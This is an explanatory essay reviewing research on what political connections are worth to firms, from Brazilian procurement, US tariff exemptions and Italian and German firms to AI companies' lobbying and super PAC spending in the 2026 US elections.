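*The Economic Returns of Firms' Political Connections* (Braga de Melo and Pinho Neto, 2026) links Brazilian procurement records to the mayoral elections of 2008 and 2012. These records show the contracts each firm received, whereas share prices can't show what favours a firm got. They also cover small firms, such as shops and printers, that have no share price. The paper looks at three kinds of tie to a candidate: the firm had donated to the candidate, had sold the campaign things like leaflets and fuel, or had an owner who belonged to a party in the candidate's coalition. The table compares firms tied to a narrow winner with firms that had the same kind of tie to a narrow loser.

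| Tie to the candidate | Chance of getting a town contract | Value of contracts, as a share of the town budget |
|---|---|---|
| Donated to the campaign | 37% higher | 72% higher |
| Sold goods or services to the campaign | 38% higher | 39% higher |
| Owner belonged to a coalition party | 20% higher | 40% higher |

The percentages are relative. If 10 in 100 donors to losing candidates got a contract (an invented figure), about 14 in 100 donors to winning candidates would. The two groups had done about equally well before the election. The gap peaked two or three years after the election and narrowed as the next one approached.

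A Brazilian mayor can help a connected firm in several ways, since the mayor structures the budget, appoints the officials who write tender specifications, and can declare an emergency to avoid normal bidding. Between 30 and 40 percent of procurement spending goes through tenders with a single bidder. In the gravel county, a friendly commissioner could help one pit a lot just by requiring a kind of stone that only it produces.

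The connected firms didn't hire more people or pay higher wages than other firms. Braga de Melo and Pinho Neto suggest that the gains may have gone to the owners, to the mayors or into investments other than labour. Their evidence doesn't settle whether the contracts were payment for help in the campaign. Firms that donated more didn't get larger contracts, but firms that sold more to a campaign did. The new mayor might have been rewarding a printer for cheap leaflets, for example, or might have learned during the campaign that the printer was reliable.

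The comparison also can't separate favours to friends from punishment of rivals' friends. Suppose that in the invented example, a firm with no ties would have had a 12 percent chance of a contract. Backing the winner then adds only 2 percentage points to a firm's chances, and backing the loser lowers them by 2. The firm may be paying partly to avoid punishment, as with the insurance in the fourth view.

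### Discretion and scrutiny

Across these studies, connections seem to be worth most when an official has wide discretion and nobody is in a good position to object. Suharto had both advantages, and the mayor of a small Brazilian town has them to a lesser degree. Geithner's Treasury was under intense public attention, but it had to decide so quickly that nobody could do much beforehand.

The wider research reviewed by Akey and colleagues mostly fits this pattern. Connected American firms pay less interest on bank loans, where a banker decides the rate, but not on debt sold in public markets, where many investors set it. They also renegotiate government contracts more successfully after winning them, when competing bidders are no longer involved. They face fewer environmental violations and lighter penalties from the financial regulator. Few studies have shown that connections change how legislators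 vote, which opponents can easily look up. But votes are also hard to study, because firms tend to support politicians who already agree with them.

The closest thing to a direct test comes from tariff exemptions. In 2018 the Trump administration put tariffs on a wide range of Chinese goods and, separately, on steel and aluminium from many countries. Importers could apply for exemptions from either set of tariffs, and a different office handled the requests for each. *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants* (Fotak, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares the decisions with firms' lobbying and with their political committees' donations in the 2016 elections, before the tariffs existed.

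| | China tariffs | Steel and aluminium tariffs |
|---|---|---|
| Office in charge | US Trade Representative | Commerce Department, with other agencies |
| Outside checks | No effective oversight and no appeal | An inspector general, plus public comments on each request |
| Requests studied | 7,015 | 14,671 |
| Share approved | 14.6% | Almost 89% |
| Donations and lobbying | Changed the odds | No detectable effect |

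A firm's chance of winning an exemption from the China tariffs was 3.9 percentage points higher if it had given one standard deviation more to Republicans (roughly the typical gap between firms), and 3.4 points lower if it had given that much more to Democrats. Extra lobbying added about 2 points. These differences are large, since only about one request in seven succeeded. The office also considered its published criteria, such as whether the importer could get the product outside China.

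A firm with good contacts might learn how to write a better application, but the penalty for supporting Democrats makes that innocent explanation less likely, because giving them money shouldn't make a firm's applications worse. Hiring lobbyists who worked for the Trump administration at some point seems to have helped, but oddly, having former officials on the board made no significant difference, according to Lehigh University's *Politically Connected Corporations Received More Exemptions from U.S. Tariffs on Chinese Imports*.

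The inspector general may have kept politics out of the steel programme, but the steel office also approved nearly nine in ten requests, so a political connection could help an applicant much less. A fairer comparison would need two equally strict programmes. The two programmes also had different products and applicants.

Donations in the United States are public, and so were the China decisions, so disclosure alone isn't enough to stop a favour. Someone, such as an inspector, a rival who can appeal or a voter, must also have the power and a reason to object. Most voters will never read a list of exemptions for machine parts, so they are unlikely to object to one.

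### Share prices and chosen friends

Fotak and colleagues also measured the value of an exemption. In the five days around an approval, the firm's shares rose about half a percent more than expected, or $51 million for the median firm in the sample. On that basis, a 3.9-percentage-point higher chance of approval is worth about $2 million per request, and the average applicant made about 19 requests.

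They argue that investors knew about the favouritism. Among firms that had made donations, approval raised the share prices of those leaning least towards Republicans by about 2.2 percent, while those leaning most towards Republicans had no significant gain, supposedly because investors had already expected them to succeed. But the size of the gap is hard to explain this way. If the first group had an 11 percent chance of approval and the second an 18 percent chance, approval should have added $0.89V$ and $0.82V$, which are almost the same. The groups were small, with 85 and 169 approvals, and the firms in them may have differed in other ways. Investors may also have taken an approval for a Democratic donor as a sign that the firm was no longer out of favour.

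A general weakness of event studies is that share prices reflect what investors expect, and investors may be wrong about a politician's influence or may be reacting to something else in the same news. Prices also reflect the value of a connection minus whatever investors expect the firm to give in return. In France, for example, connected firms created more jobs in closely contested areas before elections and were less profitable, which means politicians took part of the rent. Connections can also hurt a firm. *Guilty by Political Association* (2026) finds that between 1992 and 2018, American firms connected to a member of Congress lost value when the press first reported a scandal about that person.

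The other main weakness is that firms choose their political connections. A well-run company may hire a former minister because it is already growing, and its later success would then look like the minister's work. Studies of close elections avoid part of this problem, because a firm can't choose who narrowly wins. But they don't measure what a connection would do for a firm that never sought one, and they leave out the most secure politicians, who may be the most useful to know.

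The published record may also make connections look more valuable than they are. Akey and colleagues conclude that political ties generally raise a firm's value, but their review concentrates on published work, and studies that find no effect are often harder to publish. Researchers also tend to choose striking cases, and would have been unlikely to score Indonesian firms by their closeness to a minor deputy minister.

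### Police cameras in China

All the studies above concern ordinary firms in years when skill was still expensive. The closest work on AI companies is *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (2023), a study of China's facial-recognition industry by Martin Beraja, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman. Chinese police forces buy software that recognises faces in surveillance video. A company that wins a contract is paid and may also get to train its software on the video, which no private customer could supply in such quantities.

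To separate the value of the data from the value of the money, the three economists measured how much video each police agency could collect. They then compared companies' output before and after winning contracts, both with agencies that had many cameras and with agencies that had few. Companies with data-rich contracts then developed substantially more software for commercial customers. A second paper, *AI-tocracy* (2023), written with Andrew Kao, found that local governments bought more facial recognition after protests, and that the companies they hired innovated more and became more likely to export.

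These studies show what a contract does for a company, but not whether political connections decided who got it. A police force might well have picked the best software. The studies do add a possible link between skill and access, which the first view treats as separate inputs. If a government contract gives a company data that its rivals can't get, access produces skill, and the company's software stays better even though everyone can hire the same AI programmers. A single favour could then help the company for years after the contract ended.

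This probably matters most in fields where governments hold the best data, such as policing, health records and tax. It wouldn't help a gravel firm much unless the county gave that firm exclusive access to the geological surveys.

### The Indonesian data centre

The World Bank's example, the rigged tender for Indonesia's temporary national data centre, is a much plainer case of favouritism. The Star's *Former Indonesian communications ministry officials jailed in data centre graft case* (2026) reports that, according to a Jakarta court's verdict in March 2026, communications ministry officials removed requirements from the tender so that a company called Lintasarta could win. The company didn't meet the international safety standard the tender had originally required. It won several contracts from 2020 to 2022 and, according to the court, gained about 140.8 billion rupiah illegally.

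The judges also found that the officials had demanded money from the company they had helped. By late 2020 Lintasarta had put 40 billion rupiah of equipment into the project, and the officials threatened that it would lose the 2021 contract unless it paid 3 billion rupiah. This resembles the obsolescing bargain of the fourth view, except that the money was for the officials and not the state. One case can therefore involve both a favour to a firm and extraction from it.

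The court ordered the two most senior officials to repay a total of 8 billion rupiah, about 6 percent of what the company gained. If the court's figures are right, the officials sold their help cheaply and the company's shareholders kept most of the rent, at least until the case came to court. The two officials were sentenced to six and nine years, a procurement officer to five, and two employees of technology companies to six each. All five were considering an appeal at the time of the verdict.

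The scheme seems to have come to light because of a ransomware attack rather than a check of the tender. In June 2024 the attack hit the data centres, which held data for more than 400 government agencies, and disrupted immigration and other services. In March 2025 prosecutors opened an investigation into how the ministry had bought the centres.

The contracts were for storing government data and began two years before ChatGPT, so the case is weak evidence about AI. If AI had helped every bidder meet the safety standard, the officials would have had less need to remove the standard, but they would still have needed another reason to reject the other bidders.

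### Do connections pay more in America now?

Political connections may have become more valuable in the United States since 2025, because the government has used its discretion over individual companies more openly, as with the tariffs, the Nvidia licences and the designation of Anthropic. Research so far doesn't show whether their value has risen.

Koch and Schiereck (2025), in *How CEO donations drive stock prices*, found that five days after the 2024 election, firms whose chief executives leaned Republican in their personal donations had returned 3.5 percentage points more than firms whose chief executives leaned Democratic. Larger donations went with larger gains. But chief executives who give to Republicans may be more common in industries, such as oil, that were expected to benefit from Republican policies with or without political connections.

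After the 2000 election, an earlier study found a gap more than twice as large, of 9 percentage points, between firms with Republican and Democratic connections on their boards. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a former politician on the board is a different kind of tie from a chief executive's donation. The 2000 election also took weeks of recounts to settle, so investors had an unusual amount to learn.

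Personal ties to the president may be a better measure of political connection than party. In *Presidential Power and Shareholder Wealth*, Schabus studies firms whose links to Donald Trump predate his 2016 campaign, when few people would have sought him out for political influence. Their shares did better than other firms' around his unexpected victory, and firms that later lost their connection to his administration lost value. Repeating the study for the 2024 election would be informative but harder, because by then people seeking influence had had eight years to befriend Trump.

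Evidence on contracts is even less up to date. A 2026 study of large American companies found that those with more political power won more and larger federal contracts, on better terms, and that local politicians were more useful to them than national ones. Its data end in 2019, according to the press release *Does a company's political power affect its success in obtaining federal contracts?* In 2025, NOTUS's *DOGE's Multibillion-Dollar Contract Cuts Are Hitting Blue Districts Hardest* reported that about 12 percent of the US-based contracts cancelled by DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting office, were for work in Republican districts. About half of the cancelled contracts came from closing the foreign aid agency, whose contractors cluster around heavily Democratic Washington, so the imbalance doesn't show that the administration was punishing opponents. The count is also by district,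 so it doesn't show which firms had connections in government.

One would most expect a change in tariff exemptions. Lobbying firms have earned more than $14.6 million from work on tariffs, nearly three times the record set in 2018, according to Groundwork Collaborative, an advocacy group critical of the administration. The group says that exemptions now depend on personal connections behind closed doors. The lobbying figure shows that firms think help is worth paying for, but not that the help works. Higher tariffs also make an exemption more valuable, so firms would spend more on seeking one even if a connection improved their odds no more than before.

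Talking Points Memo's *Politically Connected Firms Benefit From Trump Tariff Exemptions Amid Secrecy, Confusion* reported in 2025 that experts were worried about firms winning narrow exemptions in private. Secrecy also makes favouritism harder to measure. Fotak and colleagues could measure it under the 2018 system because there was a list of firms that applied and failed. If a company gets its exemption through a phone call, there may be no record of the companies that asked without success. The researchers acknowledged in a brief for the Cato Institute that their findings come from a single administration, so they can't show whether another president's officials would have behaved the same way.

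Economists would need to compare industries to find out whether AI itself is making connections more valuable. They could, for example, use close elections from before and after firms began to use AI widely to see whether a connected politician's victory came to matter more to firms in industries where AI now does much of the skilled work than in those where it does little. If the value of connections rose equally in both, a more interventionist government would be the likelier cause. If it rose mainly where AI had spread, that would be the first direct evidence that AI was making connections more valuable.

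## Do firms use connections in place of innovation?

A firm with political connections may keep its customers without improving its product. In that case the connections harm the public beyond the favours themselves, because they keep better firms from replacing worse ones. Akcigit, Baslandze and Lotti (2023), in *Connecting to Power*, studied Italian firms between 1993 and 2014 and found that, relative to their size, market leaders employed more local politicians and innovated less than their rivals.

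### When a politician is worth the money

In the study's model, regulation adds a fraction $\tau$ to a firm's labour costs. A firm can escape this burden by employing a politician for a fixed fee, $w$. In the simplest version, escaping the burden raises profit by the same fraction $\tau$, so a firm that earns $P$ without a politician gains by employing one when

$$\tau P > w$$

If the burden is 5 percent of profit and the fee for a connection is 10, connecting is worthwhile only for firms with profits above 200. A firm earning 100 would pay 10 to save 5. Because the fee is fixed and the saving grows with profit, only large firms connect, which lowers their costs and makes them larger still.

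Newcomers have to overcome both the leader's product and its political protection. Suppose the biggest gravel firm escapes a 5 percent burden that a newcomer must pay. If the newcomer's gravel is 3 percent better, the leader can keep its customers by charging less. To win them, the newcomer must make gravel that is more than 5 percent better or employ a politician too. A leader that foresees this may employ a politician to keep newcomers out before its size alone would justify the fee.

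### Politicians on the payroll

Most Italian local politicians are part-time councillors, and many keep an ordinary job. Akcigit and colleagues matched a register of about 515,000 local politicians with the social security records of private-sector workers, then added company accounts, patents and local election results. They counted a firm as connected in any year when it employed at least one serving local politician.

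In the average industry, only 4.5 percent of firms were connected, but they accounted for 33.6 percent of employment. Among firms with more than 100 workers, 45 percent were connected. Some of this is chance, since a firm with a thousand workers is more likely to employ a councillor than a firm with three. Akcigit, Baslandze and Lotti's *Supplement to "Connecting to Power"* (2023) therefore compares politicians per 100 white-collar workers. The largest firm in a market, meaning one narrow industry in one region, employed about 0.3 more politicians per 100 white-collar workers than firms ranked sixth or lower, and applied for about 19 fewer patents per 100. Akcigit and colleagues call this the "leadership paradox".

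Part of the patent gap comes from how it is measured. The comparison counts patents per 100 office workers and covers only firms that applied for a patent. A firm with five office workers and one patent therefore scores 20, while a firm with 1,000 office workers and 50 patents scores 5, though the larger firm may produce most of the inventions. A comparison of intangible assets, such as patents and software, avoids this problem because it includes firms without patents. Leaders' intangible assets were also lower, by an amount equal to 3.6 percent of their annual value added.

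It is less clear that the leaders chose politics over research. About 97 percent of the politicians on company payrolls served in municipalities, most of them as ordinary council members, and more than a third were blue-collar workers. In 63 percent of cases, a firm gained its first connection through someone it already employed, which can happen without any strategic decision by the firm.

### Bigger but not more productive

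In the working-paper version, revised in 2020, Akcigit and colleagues find that connected firms were about 8 percent less likely to close in a given year, controlling for size, market share and industry. The figure was about 24 percent for firms that employed a mayor or another senior politician.

Connected firms also grew faster, but this could be because growing firms attract politicians. The study therefore also compares firms by whether their employee's party narrowly won or lost an election. Of the more than 36,000 municipal elections Italy held in the period, about 2,400 had a margin of under two percentage points. The table gives the differences in growth over the following year, in percentage points.

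| Growth in | Same firm, with a connection compared with without | Narrow winners compared with narrow losers |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | +4.0 | +3.9 |
| Value added | +1.4 | No clear difference |
| Value added per worker | −2.8 | No clear difference |
| Overall productivity | −1.9 | No clear difference |

The employment result is fairly solid. It held up when the researchers changed the statistical method, and the two groups of firms had grown at similar rates before the election. The productivity result is less certain. The best estimate of the difference in value added per worker is −1.3 points, but the margin of error is about 6 points either way, so there could have been a sizeable gain that the test missed.

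Firms on the losing side also employed politicians, so the election test measures the value of employing a politician from the governing party rather than any politician. Part of the gap between the two groups also seems to come from harm to firms on the losing side. Firms tied to parties that lost narrowly did worse than firms tied to parties that lost badly, perhaps because they had prepared for a permit or contract they didn't get.

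Weak productivity growth doesn't prove that a firm has stopped innovating. In the model, a firm that escapes a 5 percent burden on labour hires more people, including some whose work adds less, so its output per worker falls by nearly 5 percent even if its technology stays the same. Investment data are more informative. In years when a firm was connected, its intangible assets grew about 5 points more slowly, though growth in its patents hardly changed. Growth in investment also fell by 13 points after a narrow win, relative to a narrow loss. This is reasonable evidence that firms didn't use their connections to advance technology, but weaker evidence that connections made them innovate less.

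Politicians got a share of the gains. They earned 21 percent more than their co-workers, but many also had better jobs. Among people who took office while staying at the same firm, pay relative to colleagues rose by about 3.5 percent. Akcigit and colleagues estimate that this raise came to €2,311 a year for the politicians at an average connected firm, while the firm gained €9,037 in profit, so the politicians received about a fifth of the total. Their relative pay didn't fall when they left office. If the firm had been paying for influence, we would expect it to fall, although employers seldom cut wages.

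These figures are hard to reconcile with the size rule. The total gain of €11,348 is about 3.8 percent of the average firm's profit of €300,000. At that rate, if the price is only €2,311, a connection should be profitable for any firm earning more than about €61,000. Yet in a typical year 3.5 percent of the firms with accounts in the data had one. Politicians may be hard to recruit, or their wages may be only part of the price, which could also include bribes and favours to the politician's party.

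### The size rule with AI

The size rule can predict either more or fewer connections when applied to AI. This application of the model uses invented figures and keeps the fee at 10. It is not a finding of Akcigit and colleagues.

| | Profit needed to connect | Firm that earned 120 | Firm that earned 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 200 | Earns 120, no connection | Earns 300, connected |
| AI doubles everyone's profit | 200 | Earns 240, connects | Earns 600, stays connected |
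| Rivals catch up and profits halve | 200 | Earns 60, no connection | Earns 150, gives up its connection |
| AI doubles profits and halves the burden of red tape | 400 | Earns 240, no connection | Earns 600, stays connected |

If AI makes firms more profitable, mid-sized firms can afford a politician for the first time. If competition forces firms to pass the savings on to customers, even some large firms can no longer justify the fee. The last row combines higher profits with the second view, in which AI reduces political rents. Software that fills in the forms cuts the burden from 5 to 2.5 percent, so a politician who can remove it is worth less to a firm of any given size.

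Politicians may also raise their price. If the fee doubled along with profits, the threshold would double too, and no firm would change its decision. But in the supplement's bargaining version of the model, the politician's pay depends partly on the firm's gain and partly on what the politician could get elsewhere. Suppose the politician could get 10 elsewhere and the two sides split any surplus above that equally. The firm now earning 240 gains 12 from the connection and pays 11, so it still connects even though the politician takes part of the new profit.

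The size rule leaves out the defensive motive, which cheap AI could strengthen. Let $r$ be the interest rate, $p$ the yearly rate at which newcomers with a better product arrive, and $\tilde{p}$ the lower rate at which they displace a leader that has a connection. Rearranging the model's condition, a firm connects when its profit without a connection is above

$$\frac{w}{1+\tau-\dfrac{r+\tilde{p}}{r+p}}$$

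If a connection stops no newcomers, $\tilde{p}$ equals $p$ and the threshold is still 200. If the interest rate is 5 percent, a connection stops four newcomers in ten, and newcomers arrive at a rate of 2 percent a year, the threshold falls to about 61. If AI makes entry cheaper and the arrival rate rises to 10 percent, the threshold falls to about 32. The firm whose profit fell from 300 to 150 would then keep its politician after all, because it faces more newcomers.

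The strength of this motive depends on how much better the newcomers are. A 5 percent cost advantage stops a rival whose product is 3 percent better, but not one whose product is 30 percent better. If AI helps newcomers make large improvements, so that a connection stops only one in ten of them, the threshold at the 10 percent arrival rate rises from 32 to about 86. Leaders therefore have the most reason to seek protection if AI brings a stream of rivals who are each slightly better.

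The model also has a single firm serving each market until a better one replaces it. Real gravel firms share markets, and cheap AI may gradually reduce the leading firm's profits without driving that firm out.

### Connections as a way round bad rules

In a more favourable theory, which economists call "greasing the wheels", connections make the economy more efficient when they help firms get round a bad rule or a badly run office. Suppose a good gravel pit has waited two years for a permit because the county office keeps losing the file. One of the pit's employees sits on the council and knows whom to phone, so the pit opens and builders get cheaper gravel.

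Italy is a promising place for this argument because local politicians gained control over permits and licences when reforms moved power closer to citizens after the "Clean Hands" corruption investigation of the early 1990s, as Microeconomic Insights' *Connecting to power* explains. Meanwhile, the bureaucracy became less efficient. Akcigit and colleagues measured each industry's regulatory burden by how often newspaper articles about it mentioned words such as "regulation", "licence" and "red tape". Connections were more common in industries with a heavier burden, but no more common in industries that sold more to the government. This suggests that firms valued politicians more for help with rules than for public contracts. But an earlier study by Federico Cingano and Paolo Pinotti suggests that public contracts mattered more. Among Italian manufacturers with at least 50 workers, it found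 that connected firms earned more mainly because public buyers shifted their spending to them.

Akcigit and colleagues accept that connections have some value in helping firms get around regulation, and they try to weigh this against the harm. They estimate that regulation lowers Italian output by about 4 percent. Connected firms produce a third of that output and escape the burden, which recovers 1.2 percent. But connections also seem to reduce the entry of new firms by 38 percent. New firms account for about a third of productivity growth, so growth falls from 1 percent a year to 0.88 percent. This lowers the present value of output by 3 percent, for a net loss of 1.8 percent.

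The net loss depends heavily on the 38 percent estimate, which comes from a correlation. Markets with more connected firms had less entry, but newcomers might have stayed away because those markets were declining. If connections reduced entry by only 15 percent, the gain and the loss would roughly cancel. Some of the missing entry, though far from all of it, also moved to neighbouring provinces.

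The estimated gain is also questionable because the model assumes that the rules firms escape have no benefits. The Italian government's estimate of the administrative burden on business, €31 billion a year, includes paperwork for workplace safety, fire prevention and the environment. A firm that uses a councillor to skip a pointless stamp makes the economy more efficient, but the model also counts it as a gain when a firm skips a fire inspection and leaves someone else to bear the risk.

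### Members of the German parliament

Germany is a useful comparison because its national politicians are more prominent and face closer scrutiny. Diegmann, Pohlan and Weber (2025), in *Do Politicians Affect Firm Outcomes?*, linked members of the federal parliament and candidates for it to the owners, managers and supervisory boards of German firms from 2000 to 2019. Few firms were connected to a politician, but their share, weighted by size, roughly doubled over the period.

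The study matches 1,514 firms that appointed a current or former member of parliament with similar firms that filled the same kind of post with someone else. It also uses the ranked candidate lists that German parties submit in each state. A party's vote decides how far down its list the seats go, so the study compares firms whose executive took the last seat with firms whose executive was next in line.

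Connected firms were less likely to close, as in Italy, and their credit ratings improved. Employment grew faster after a firm appointed a politician, especially a former one, but not after someone already at the firm won a seat. If political power had caused the growth, employment should also have grown faster after a win. Diegmann and colleagues conclude that the politicians they studied were good managers. Their explanation is plausible, but a firm may also appoint a well-known politician when it is about to expand.

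They also find signs of direct favours. After an executive won a seat, firms whose management hadn't changed became more likely to win subsidies and public contracts, although not all of these estimates are statistically clear. In an earlier version, Diegmann and colleagues (2024) judged subsidies and contracts less important than credit ratings. The productivity findings have also changed. The 2025 version reports no improvement, while Diegmann and colleagues' May 2026 revision reports effects that vary with the politician's mandate.

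German firms seem to value politicians for holding a seat in parliament. When a member of parliament who also held a post in a firm narrowly lost their seat, they became about 20 percentage points more likely to leave the post. The firm became about 7 points more likely to appoint another sitting member, which firms otherwise rarely did. This looks much more deliberate than the connection an Italian firm gains when one of its workers wins a place on the town council. But many of the German organisations were associations, such as welfare charities. Politicians also often sit on the boards of utilities and public banks to represent the public owners, so a post on such a board isn't necessarily an attempt by the organisation to buy influence.

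The German study doesn't measure patents or research spending, so it can't test the leadership paradox. It does suggest that connected firms survive longer outside Italy too, and that a politician may sometimes help a firm by managing it well.

### From Italian towns to AI

The Italian results apply most directly to firms like the gravel company, which need permits from local officials and sell to customers nearby. The link between connections and low entry by new firms was concentrated in the quarter of industries with the most bureaucracy. It nearly disappeared in industries that export a large share of what they make, because a mayor can do little to protect a firm from rivals when most of its customers live elsewhere.

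The study is of limited use for predicting how AI companies themselves will behave. Only 3.4 percent of Italian computer-services firms employed a local politician, compared with 15.5 percent of electricity and gas firms and 25.4 percent of water utilities. The study also leaves out lobbyists, donations and ties to national officials, which matter more for getting an export licence or a defence contract than employing a local councillor does.

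For other firms, the study supports the idea that connections can help a firm grow without a clear gain in productivity. But the leading Italian firms had their connections when skill was still expensive, so cheap AI can't have been their reason for seeking them. The data end in 2014, so they can't show whether firms seek more connections when their rivals suddenly become more skilled.

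## What the AI industry's political spending shows

AI companies sell the skill that has become cheap, so they should be among the first to notice if political access is now what firms lack. Their spending on American politics has risen quickly since 2024, but it is still tiny compared with what they spend on chips and buildings. Most of the candidates they backed in the closest races of November 2026 lost.

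### Donations and lobbying

The large donations began after the 2024 election, when AI companies joined others in giving millions of dollars to President Trump's inaugural fund. The industry then turned to Congress. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million that AI companies, executives and investors gave to industry-affiliated super PACs and "dark money" groups before the 2026 midterm elections. A super PAC may spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates, and a dark money group can do so without naming its donors.

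*AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) explains that much of this money went to two networks with opposite aims. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its largest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards and is backed by Anthropic. *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026), a New York Post report, puts Anthropic's gifts to the network's Public First Action at $40 million.

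*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic stipulated that its money could not be used on elections. Earle reports that Public First Action still gave $3 million to a group backing a candidate in New York. Both can be true, because a group that receives $20 million for other work can spend its other donors' money on campaigns. The condition therefore probably does little to limit what the network as a whole can spend on elections.

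OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia also together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61 percent more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). They have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", but Anthropic's $40 million supports regulation.

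*AI's Political Impact* also reports that the number of firms lobbying in the United States on AI-related issues nearly doubled between 2019 and 2025, while lobbying on immigration hardly changed, so this wasn't simply a general boom in lobbying. But Congress has at least 99 AI bills before it, and a company facing a new law has reason to lobby whether or not its engineers have become cheaper. The count also misses the firms that matter most to the first view, in which political access becomes the scarce input. A gravel company that saved money on engineers and spent it on lobbying for permits would report lobbying on permits, not AI.

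### The 2026 elections

The industry's most expensive fight was over a Democratic primary for Congress in June 2026. One candidate, Alex Bores, was a state legislator who had co-written New York's RAISE Act on AI safety. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, while Sledge puts the total at $21.3 million. In the 1990s, the two parties' candidates together spent about $810,000 on an average House election. Even after adjusting for inflation, the AI groups spent more than ten times as much on this one primary.

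Bores lost, but it is unclear what Leading the Future gained, because the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), Bores thought the spending had at least drawn more attention to AI as a political issue.

The table shows the larger sums the AI groups spent in competitive races with a result by November 4, as listed in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). Some of the money went into the primaries for those seats.

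| Race | Who spent, and how | Amount | Did that side win in November? |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future, for Darline Graham | $4.1 million | No |
| Michigan, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, for Mike Rogers | Just over $1 million | No |
| Alabama, 2nd district | Public First, for Rhett Marques | $960,000 | No |
| Maine, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, for Susan Collins | $810,000 | No |
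| North Carolina, 1st district | Guardrails Alliance, against Laurie Buckhout | $612,000 | Yes |
| Colorado, 8th district | Public First, against Gabe Evans | $600,000 | Yes |
| North Carolina, 1st district | Leading the Future, for Laurie Buckhout | $509,000 | No |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First, for Pete Ricketts | $263,000 | Yes |

Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative AI group, while Guardrails Alliance describes itself as a group of workers and activists who want stronger rules. Stan gives a higher figure for South Carolina, $4.8 million.

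These results don't prove that the money was useless, because a national swing could have defeated the losing candidates whatever the AI groups spent. All of them were Republicans, and Democrats won control of Congress (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*). The money may even have hurt the losing candidates. Graham's opponent called her "Data Center Darline", and voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures that night. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

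A high win rate can overstate what political spending achieved. The AI networks copied the methods of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC whose spokesman said it had backed winners in 86 of 93 races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that Fairshake's side won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive races. Leading the Future likewise put most of its general-election money, about $10 million, into safe seats.

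Money spent on a certain winner can't change the result but may earn the donor a hearing afterwards, so this pattern looks more like buying access than the campaign against Bores does. Sledge's alternative explanation is that AI had become so unpopular that its super PACs avoided close races. Either way, most of the $50.7 million that the two networks spent in primaries went to races where the outcome was in doubt, which means that for most of the year they were trying to influence who held office.

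### Small sums beside the chips

Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, the most of any Big Tech firm (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). At that rate it would spend $23.6 million in a year, about 0.02 percent of the $145 billion that Fortune reported in October as the upper end of Meta's planned capital spending for 2026. Politics also doesn't seem to be taking a growing share of the industry's budget. Lobbying by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia rose 61 percent, while forecasters expected the largest technology companies' capital spending to rise 75 percent, though these are mostly different companies.

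Access to officials may be worth far more to Meta than the 0.02 percent it spends on lobbying. Officials can't legally sell their decisions, so the price of a lobbyist may be far below the value of a favourable ruling.

The AI industry's $180 million in donations is large by the standards of politics. It is nearly three times what oil and gas companies and their employees gave to candidates and parties in 2000, which was $33.6 million, or about $65 million in today's money.

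But the contest model predicts far more spending than this. In that model, two equal rivals together spend half the value of the prize, so $180 million would imply a prize of only $360 million. But OpenAI and Anthropic are each worth close to $1 trillion, so a rule that changed the value of just one of them by 0.1 percent would be worth about $1 billion. If the prize were $10 billion (an invented figure), the two sides would spend as little as $180 million only if effort hardly affected the result. Outspending the other side two to one would then raise a side's chance of winning only from 50 percent to 50.6 percent.

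### Why is there so little money in politics?

In 1972, Gordon Tullock asked why American campaigns cost only about $200 million when government decisions affected hundreds of billions. Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder found the same gap in *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003). Defence contractors and their employees gave $13.2 million in 2000, when the government bought about $134 billion from the industry. The paper also cites an estimate implying that $192,000 in donations saved a sugar subsidy worth more than $5 billion over five years.

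Companies donated less than they would have if donations reliably earned such returns. Of the 500 largest American companies, 40 percent had no political action committee, the fund through which a company's managers can donate to candidates. The existing committees rarely gave as much as the law allowed.

Donations may buy very little influence. Ansolabehere and colleagues reviewed nearly 40 studies of votes in Congress and found that in three out of four tests, donations had no statistically significant effect or seemed to reduce support. They also studied the scores, from 0 to 100, that the US Chamber of Commerce gave House members for voting its way between 1978 and 1994. An extra $60,000 from corporate political action committees was associated with a change of at most 2 points, while replacing a Democrat with a Republican was associated with a change of more than 30. When they followed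 the same members over time, the effect of donations disappeared.

However, outsiders can easily watch votes, and donations seemed to matter for the 2018 China tariff exemptions. An AI company might similarly gain more from one export licence or one clause in a draft rule than from a senator's vote.

Influence might also be real but cheap, because a group with $100 million can frighten many legislators and spend money only against the few who defy it. The campaign against Bores may have been partly a warning to other legislators. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, says the super PACs on that side aim to block state AI rules and punish lawmakers who push them. If such threats work, the spending on record understates the influence. But they work only while legislators believe them, and the November elections made them less believable. White argues that Fairshake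 lost much of its power to frighten legislators when Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat in Ohio despite $64 million of crypto spending against him.

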